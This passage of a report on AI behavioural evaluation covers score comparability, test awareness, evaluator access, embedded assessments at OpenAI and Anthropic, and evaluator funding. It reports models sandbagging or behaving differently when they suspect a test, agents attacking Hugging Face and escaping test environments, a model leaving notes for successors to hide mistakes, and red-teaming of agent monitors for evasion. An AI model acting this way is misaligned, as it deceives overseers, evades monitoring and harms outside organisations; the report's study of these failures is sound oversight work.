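where M₁ and M₂ are the reference models' average scores on the old and new versions, and S₁ and S₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. The averages are 14 and 21 and the standard deviations are 4 and 6, so the converted score is 14 + (4/6) × (12 − 21) = 8%. On the new version the later model appears to sit between the old scores of 10% and 14%, but it actually misbehaves less than any of the reference models.

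This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both versions measure the same behaviour.
- The relationship between the scores is a straight line, and it continues below the lowest reference model's 15%.
- The later model responds to the change of version in the same way as the reference models.
- The reference models have not changed between runs, which testers cannot always confirm when a company hosts them.
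- The reference scores are precise. Even with 1,860 independent runs, a score of 21% has a margin of error of almost 2 points either way.

A reference model with a very low rate would make the conversion more reliable, because the testers would no longer have to extend the line beyond their data.

METR's figures show that there may be no simple way to convert old scores into new ones. It lists old and new horizons for seven models. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%. The seven models stayed in the same order, but no single multiplier would have turned the old scores into the new ones. The doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. When models are still available, rerunning the test on them is therefore much better than converting their old scores.

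When a test is revised, older models often aren't rerun on the new version. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some were never near the frontier. For the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. If the new tasks would have lowered those early estimates, as they lowered GPT-4's, the combined trend understates how fast time horizons have grown.

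In the password example, if the testers lose one of the three reference models, they can no longer check whether a straight line is right, because a straight line fits any two points. If only the middle model is still available, they know that 14% became 21% but not whether the new version multiplies scores by 1.5 or adds 7 points. The later model's 12% could then be equivalent to 8% or 5% on the old version. If no reference models are left, they should start a new series and show the break.

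Testers can reduce this risk by including open-weight models among the references and keeping their own copies. They can also run draft scenarios on a model before its company withdraws it, as METR did with a version of GPT-4 and with o1-preview. If the old and new versions of the test share several hundred scenarios and use the same harness, testers can also use stored results to compare a withdrawn model with a new one on those scenarios.

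METR will need such links again. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Results like that depend on human judgement, so a later team would have to check that its judges were as strict as the first ones.

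METR also does not publish on a schedule. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure, but it does not promise to test every model. The copy of its tracker with updates up to May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without time-horizon estimates. In early October, the last update logged in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* was still dated 8 May.

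### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging shows how hard it is to separate good behaviour from evaluation awareness. The model scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, even though high scores seemed to threaten its release. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples without the threat. The threat was meant to give the model a motive to underperform, but it apparently also revealed the purpose of the test.

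A model's awareness that it is being tested does less harm to a capability test than to a behavioural one. In a capability test, a model that recognises the test and does its best still shows what it can do. It hides its ability only if it fails on purpose. In a behavioural test, the model may behave as it expects the testers to want, so the result may not show how it behaves outside tests, which is what readers want to know.

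Test awareness distorts a series more than a single study because it can change from one model to the next. Suppose models use the password in 6% of runs when they do not suspect a test and 1% when they do. If an older model is suspicious in 10% of runs and a newer one in 50%, their overall rates will be 5.5% and 3.5%. The measured rate would fall by more than a third, although both models would use the password equally often with a user they did not suspect of testing them.

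Removing the suspicious runs would solve this only if testers could identify all of them and the scenarios that aroused suspicion were otherwise like the rest. Testers can see a model's reasoning only if the developer provides it, as OpenAI has done for METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

A sounder approach is to publish how often each model shows awareness of being tested alongside how often it misbehaves. Testers can also write pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they seem. If a model behaves much better in the artificial one, there is little reason to trust its overall score. The paired scenarios and the signs counted as awareness should stay the same across models, because changing them would create false trends.

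### Petri as a shared instrument

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing model behaviour, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the user and makes up the responses of any software tools, while the model under test replies over many turns. A "judge" model scores the finished transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy. The first release included 111 instructions, which Anthropic had tried on 14 models.

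Anyone can inspect Petri's code and run it on a competitor's model, which removes much of the need to trust a developer's private software. It can also find problems that nobody had thought to write a test for. But its flexibility is a weakness in a test meant to be rerun for years. The auditor adapts to each reply, so it can hold quite different conversations with two models even when it starts from the same instruction. A better auditor may also draw out more misbehaviour from an unchanged model.

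To use Petri for a series, testers would have to fix the versions of the auditor and judge, preferably using open-weight models, which they could keep. They could also record the opening turns of a conversation and give every model the same recording to continue. This would make comparisons fairer, but the recording would contain another model's replies, which might be unlike those the model under test would give.

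The number of instructions also limits how small a difference the test can detect. If conversations that share an instruction have a correlation of 0.3, 111 instructions can provide the equivalent of at most 370 independent trials, however many conversations the testers run. Telling a rate of 4% from one of 6% takes about 1,860 independent trials per model when the samples are separate. The 111 instructions also cover many different behaviours, so a series on any one behaviour would need far more instructions. Since the original instructions are public, some of the new ones would have to stay secret.

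Two organisations that both use Petri may get different results if they choose different auditors, judges or settings. Before combining their results, they should each test the same reference models and check whether the scores agree.

### From test rates to real use

A 4% rate in the password test estimates how often an agent misuses a password when a job presents a similar temptation, not how often it does so across ordinary jobs. The overall frequency is that rate multiplied by the share of jobs that present the temptation. If one job in 10,000 does, and the agent misuses the password in 4% of those, misuse will occur in 4 jobs per million, or 400 times a day at 100 million jobs a day. Outsiders can estimate the misuse rate by testing, but estimating how often the temptation arises requires records of real use that developers hold.

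Tests also simplify the situations they imitate. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, argues from company data that the gap between tests and real work is wider. In OpenAI's internal use, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend. The two measurements use different tasks and ways of judging success, so METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, but the difference suggests that readers should check whether a trend holds in a new setting before applying it there.

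Behavioural tests probably have more trouble with this than coding tests, since harms such as dependence on a chatbot may develop only over weeks of use. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and AI interact.

Drug regulators deal with a similar gap by collecting reports of side effects after approval. Reports to the American vaccine database helped reveal a risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to different dosing advice for boys and young men. Weidinger and colleagues recommend similar monitoring of AI models after release, to show which tests predicted real problems and help testers improve the others. For the password test, a developer could report how often its monitors caught each successive model logging in without authorisation. If the models that did worse on the test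 also did worse in use, readers would have good reason to take the series seriously.

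## What access evaluators get, and what they may publish

Anyone with an account can test a released model for sycophancy. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to find out whether an unreleased model has tried to evade the developer's monitoring, and the developer can set conditions on what they publish. Assessments that depend more on that cooperation are usually harder for others to repeat.

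### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the replies and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal measurements. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply), and train it further.

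The table applies these distinctions to behaviour and adds embedded assessment, in which outsiders have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

| Access | Behaviour that evaluators can measure | Whether an outsider could repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Sycophancy, lying under pressure, attempts to persuade, and anything else that appears in replies to ordinary users | Yes, while the developer keeps the same version available |
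| Pre-release checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some stage of training) | The same behaviour before release, and how it changes during training | Only if the developer keeps that copy and lets others use it |
| Model without its usual safeguards | What the model does when nothing blocks or filters its replies | Only with the developer's permission, except for open-weight models |
| Reasoning and internals | Signs that the model suspects a test, plans to deceive or is holding back | Only with the developer's permission, except for open-weight models |
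| Embedded assessment | Behaviour during training and in the developer's own use of its models, and whether monitors catch it | Only by another team with similar access |

Public access suits behavioural tests better than capability tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards around a public service can hide a model's capabilities. But an evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot treats its users should leave those safeguards in place, because users encounter them too.

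Request limits and short deadlines can still hinder an evaluation. In the earlier example, with ten runs per scenario, telling a misbehaviour rate of 4% from one of 6% took about 6,880 runs per model. An evaluator would have to complete almost 1,400 runs a day to finish in five working days, or about 340 a day to finish in 20, and people would still have to check the grading. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

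OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of subjects including scheming, deception and hacking. A checkpoint's results may not apply to the released version, because the developer can keep training the model after the test. For a public series, evaluators would have to rerun the test on the released version.

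They would also need the developer to keep that version available after a newer one replaces it. Charnock and colleagues call this stable access and consider it important for replication. Stable access also makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

Removing safeguards can mean that the evaluator switches off a separate filter that screens the model's replies, which leaves the model itself unchanged. It can also mean that the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests. Evaluators can use this version to find out what the model could help a criminal do, but its rate of misbehaviour may be a poor guide to how the version on sale behaves.

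Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of replies some tests need. Log-probabilities record how likely a model was to produce each possible next word or piece of a word. If a model gives the less common of two verdicts 13% of the time, an estimate based on 21 replies, the number Huang and Zhang collected for each vignette, has a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87 / 21), or about 7 percentage points. If the verdict is a single word and the model gives it immediately, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read the 13% from one reply. This doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning in that particular reply.

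Companies have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and some of its design. They also tend to keep the model's reasoning private, though evaluators need it to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. An outsider who repeats a test through the public service might therefore reproduce the rate of misbehaviour without being able to tell whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

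### What the levels tell a reader

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they believe match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
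| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the advice on when to use them transfers poorly to tests of behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 release was only an update to an existing model, GPT-4o, but it made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Black-box access would probably still have been enough to measure the change if an evaluator had had a suitable test and time to run it before launch.

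*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditors depend heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI and considered it the peak of practice in January 2026.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
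- AAL-3 examines the company more fully and takes less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 adds continuous verification strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. An evaluator might study a model's activations in detail but still learn only about the model, dates and documents that the company selected. Readers need to trust the developer much less when anyone can rerun a black-box test on a released model.

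Neither scale shows whether this year's result is comparable with last year's. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and withdraw them once those conditions change. That would help stop readers from treating an old finding as current, but it would not show how results change over time.

### Embedded assessments before November 2026

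Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A developer may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the danger during that time depends partly on the developer's monitoring and procedures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so no test of the finished model could have prevented the attack.

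Earlier that year, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. As part of the pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine he was a malicious version of Claude trying to operate without being caught.

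METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, then did two separate projects at OpenAI. The projects overlapped in time and are easy to confuse.

| | Anthropic monitoring exercise | OpenAI incident investigation | OpenAI monitoring exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood | One from METR and one from Redwood |
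| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site, over three visits | Three weeks |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | How much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could disable or evade the monitoring |
| Publication | Public report with sensitive details removed | Public report | Broad summary of a 61-page internal report |

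The evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. METR considered one of the flaws at Anthropic very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's systems. This is good evidence that embedded work can reveal problems that remote testing would miss.

The incident investigators had less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they could not send requests to the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Another team that gave the same records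 to different agents might have reached different conclusions.

In the monitoring exercise, the two evaluators could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes this as a deep level of access. But METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times).

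OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness they had found affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's programme of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the programme's four assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, had already tested OpenAI's models or behaviour like that of its models. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces a reply.

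| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and correct training | Unconfirmed | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
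| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further monitoring exercise agreed in principle | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's private tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | One report, limited to released models |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for successful responses or actions. METR will examine a chosen reinforcement learning run for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two organisations have agreed.

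Apollo will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Even if Apollo could recognise every subversion attempt and found none in a random sample of 30,000 internal tasks, models could still have made about 1,000 attempts in ten million tasks. Apollo's report will be easier to interpret if it states how many tasks Apollo examined and how Apollo chose them.

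Transluce's work is most relevant to the lack of a public record, because it will examine behavioural tests that outsiders cannot see. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access to a few models with their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, documents, and many transcripts from training and testing. Transluce can also run some of its own tests. If it finds that OpenAI's deception test misses a common kind of deception, readers will know to give less weight to the company's scores, including some they have already seen.

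The programme has three main kinds of restriction on publication:

- OpenAI can ask for redactions. Apollo's terms let it remove confidential information, even when this is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce may say publicly if restrictions had a meaningful effect on its own.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
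- Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step known as attestation, or Apollo establishes the finding some other way.

The attestation rule could substantially affect what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an earlier version of a model learned to conceal its mistakes. Apollo can report the episode if it finds it in the records it has permission to use. If those records cover a different period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

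The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report when the evaluator cannot obtain the supporting records.

### The promise of employee-like access

The programme offers less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues take the phrase to mean access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

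In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to speak to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with approved staff. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

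Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. It also objects that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve the individual assessors. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, but he thinks the work is valuable and the assessors are well chosen.

Some of these restrictions are more damaging than others. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for approving individual assessors. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to the individual inspectors who visit them, partly to protect industrial secrets. Transluce says OpenAI can screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening need not bias the findings unless OpenAI uses it to exclude critics.

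The list of approved employees is more worrying. Staff may know about a failure that appears in no document, and Von Arx says that conversations with them help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who can't talk to evaluators until the company has heard about the conversation may decide not to talk to them.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, defended the programme by saying that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons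 of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

The absence of settled standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain the gap between the programme and the promise, because standards were no more settled in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement connected the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he suspects a retreat from it. Transluce intends to carry out a follow-up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, which should test that suspicion better.

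Before Altman's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an ongoing arrangement. METR's three weeks at Anthropic do not fulfil that pledge, because they came months before it. It is unclear what the company has put in place since, who the evaluators are, or what they may publish. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, which is evidence of continued outside scrutiny but does not establish a permanent programme.

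Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment. Neither statement is a commitment with dates or terms.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and Williams's paper comes mainly from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It sets out seven questions for developers and evaluators to settle before an assessment. The last column compares its recommendations with what OpenAI and its assessors have announced.

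| Question | Main options | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | At least all three | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees doing similar work | Selected models, records and staff |
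| How long should the assessment last? | A fixed, flexible or continuous period | Continuous | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | By agreement, with a second Transluce assessment planned |
| What terms should apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce will report refusals |
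| What should the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of a review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or government | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, with government as a later resort | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and then the Safety and Security Committee |

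The main argument for continuous assessment is that developers keep changing their internal systems. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, when the company was already expanding it. By the time they published their summary three months later, OpenAI had changed the system. Evaluators who had stayed could have tested the fixes and examined the new version.

Continuous work would also tie up scarce staff. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time, their four-month pilot will take 24 person-months. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to move people from pre-release testing and research, though they expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time. Until then, embedded assessments at a few companies could leave fewer people for tests that cover every company's models.

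Quarterly reports would provide the regular schedule that a public measure needs, but their results might not be comparable from one quarter to the next. Embedded evaluators are supposed to investigate whatever looks most worrying, so one report might cover deception in training and the next might cover the security of internal agents. To show a trend, the evaluators would have to set aside time each quarter to run the same test and publish its result alongside their new investigations.

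The paper also suggests reassuring developers with contracts that let them withdraw before the evaluators publish, which would undermine such a series. If companies withdrew when their results were bad, the published results would make models look better than they are. Readers might not know which results were missing unless the evaluators could announce withdrawals.

### Whether depth has to cost openness

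Embedded evaluators can discover things that nobody could find through a public service. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing only the finished model might never think to look for that. But outsiders can't check the finding, because they don't have the training records.

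Some of the secrecy exists because publishing the evidence could do harm. A detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or teach a future model how to avoid detection if it entered the training data. Evaluators can reasonably report how serious such a flaw is without explaining how it works.

Evaluators' right to disclose redactions depends on their contracts, which already differ. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions after the summer exercise. METR's pilot with four developers, however, came with a public statement that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to explain how redactions affect their findings. These rights protect readers from being misled by undisclosed cuts, but readers must still trust the evaluator when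 a conclusion is published without its evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. If Transluce finds that such a model often deceives its users, the board's committee will learn about it, but the public will not. OpenAI may later release the model or a closely related one, but the behaviour could have changed by then. A series limited to released models would therefore miss problems that disappeared before release and any problems in models that OpenAI never released.

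Evaluators can make some deep findings repeatable by turning them into public tests. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, they could write scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and can leave notes for its successor, then count how often it recommends concealment. Anyone could run those scenarios on later models. The results would show whether released models still had the tendency, but they would not confirm what happened in the original training run.

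A second embedded team could also analyse the same records independently. This would be especially useful when evaluators rely on AI agents to read the transcripts. A second team would roughly double the staff needed and give more people access to confidential material, so it makes most sense for findings that might delay a release or lead to new safeguards.

### Legal protection and the risks of testing

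Outsiders who test public models have no negotiated contract to protect them. A researcher who tries to provoke harmful behaviour may break a company's terms of use, and the company could close the account or threaten to sue. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, therefore recommends that developers run flaw-reporting programmes with legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

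Such a promise would help a public series continue after a bad result. If a company can close an evaluator's account after an embarrassing report, the evaluator may soften the next one or lose access altogether. A safe harbour would do more to keep the series going if it also protected accounts, because researchers who win a legal dispute can still miss a year of data while their accounts are closed.

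Embedded evaluators face a different legal risk, which is that their notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Developers that voluntarily admit evaluators take on a risk that competitors avoid by keeping them out. The paper suggests that evaluators agree to notify the developer, where the law allows, of any demand for their records, and to ask courts to keep sensitive material confidential.

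Safe harbours cannot reasonably cover every kind of test. In 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Charnock and colleagues list an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models, and three incidents at Anthropic in which models reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. They also mention a report of a similar incident involving a Meta model.

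These incidents are a good reason to restrict some access. An outside evaluator with a capable model, no safeguards and a badly isolated network could cause the same damage. Developers can reasonably insist on secure facilities, activity logs and a way to stop the test at once.

Developers' own precautions have failed, which weakens the argument for leaving dangerous tests to them. On-site assessment is a compromise in which outsiders can design and observe a dangerous test on equipment the developer controls, provided that someone has first checked that the equipment is isolated. Testing whether a chatbot keeps a correct answer when questioned about it is not comparably dangerous, so researchers should be able to run such a test on any released model and publish the result without asking permission.

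## Who pays evaluators, and how independence is protected

Even a test that needs no developer's permission costs money for staff and computing time. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developers, leaving about 166 others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and some receive money from companies whose models they help to test.

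A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the outside evaluators' funding, and the study found this funding more concentrated than chance would explain. Such a test generally compares the real pattern with many random ones. For example, if 20 funders made 40 grants and the funder of each grant were picked at random, the probability that any funder made eight or more would be less than 2%. If one funder had made twelve, chance would be a poor explanation.

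But foundations differ greatly in size, so a large one would support more evaluators than a small one even if it judged every application on merit. The finding suggests that a few funders' decisions could badly damage outside evaluation, though it doesn't show that any funder has influenced a result.

The study covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Funding would be more concentrated than the study found if the undisclosed money came mostly from funders already counted, and less concentrated if it came from many small donors. A confidential contract with a developer could hide a direct conflict of interest. Even disclosed sources can be hard to trace, because some donors give to pooled funds, which then make grants in the funds' names. A count based on system cards also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation.

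### What evaluators live on

METR has grown quickly on donations. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. An entry of 14 August 2026 in METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. These commitments may cover several years, so the figure is not necessarily an annual budget.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though developers do give it a large amount of free access to their models. It names foundations, individual donors and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In *Featured Research*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which include its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

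Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying that price for Apollo's embedded assessment, or how it pays Transluce and Goodfire.

Commercial evaluation is growing. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and said that demand for its work was growing fast. It is also setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If developers buy that software, Apollo will be evaluating its own customers.

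Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September 2026. Accenture already had a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in the companies' press releases. Epoch AI, which publishes capability scores, also does paid work for industry. It says on its *support us* page that it charges at least as much as industry consultants, discloses sponsorship and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research.

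Evaluators funded by donations often share donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main 2025 supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Two of them, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also on METR's list of donors.

Donations can also be erratic. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may exaggerate the change in its support, because a non-profit can record a multi-year grant as revenue in a single year. Still, promising ten years of annual tests would be risky for an organisation with such uneven income.

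### How dependence can bias a result

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises these conditions as covering model access, payment that depends on results, and recusal (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). According to NPR, the standard includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest, and several organisations have adopted it.

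An evaluator that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The best-known case in auditing is the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud and also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

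*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that research on financial auditing shows such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, but it gives no figures. The two historical cases show that fees can corrupt judgement, but they don't show how often this happens or which remedy works.

The simplest safeguard is to ban payment that depends on the result, as Apollo does. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from earning more when they find more failures, because that could tempt them to exaggerate. Evaluators would still hope for repeat business under either rule. Arthur Andersen, for example, had a valuable client to lose whether or not any fee depended on a clean audit.

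A developer can put pressure on an evaluator by limiting its access to a model, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. SecureBio disclosed these limits, which let readers take them into account but did not get it more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would take legal mandates for outside evaluation. Another proposal is for government institutes to negotiate access for evaluators.

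METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has still published weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems, but nobody can tell whether it would have been harsher without free access. Evaluators could avoid the problem by paying for their own computing, though long tests of AI agents would be expensive.

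**Equity.** Some evaluators used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A rule like this doesn't cover the organisation's own investments. Epoch AI, for instance, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its portfolio is diversified, so it has less reason to favour any one company, but it may have some reason to want the whole industry to do well.

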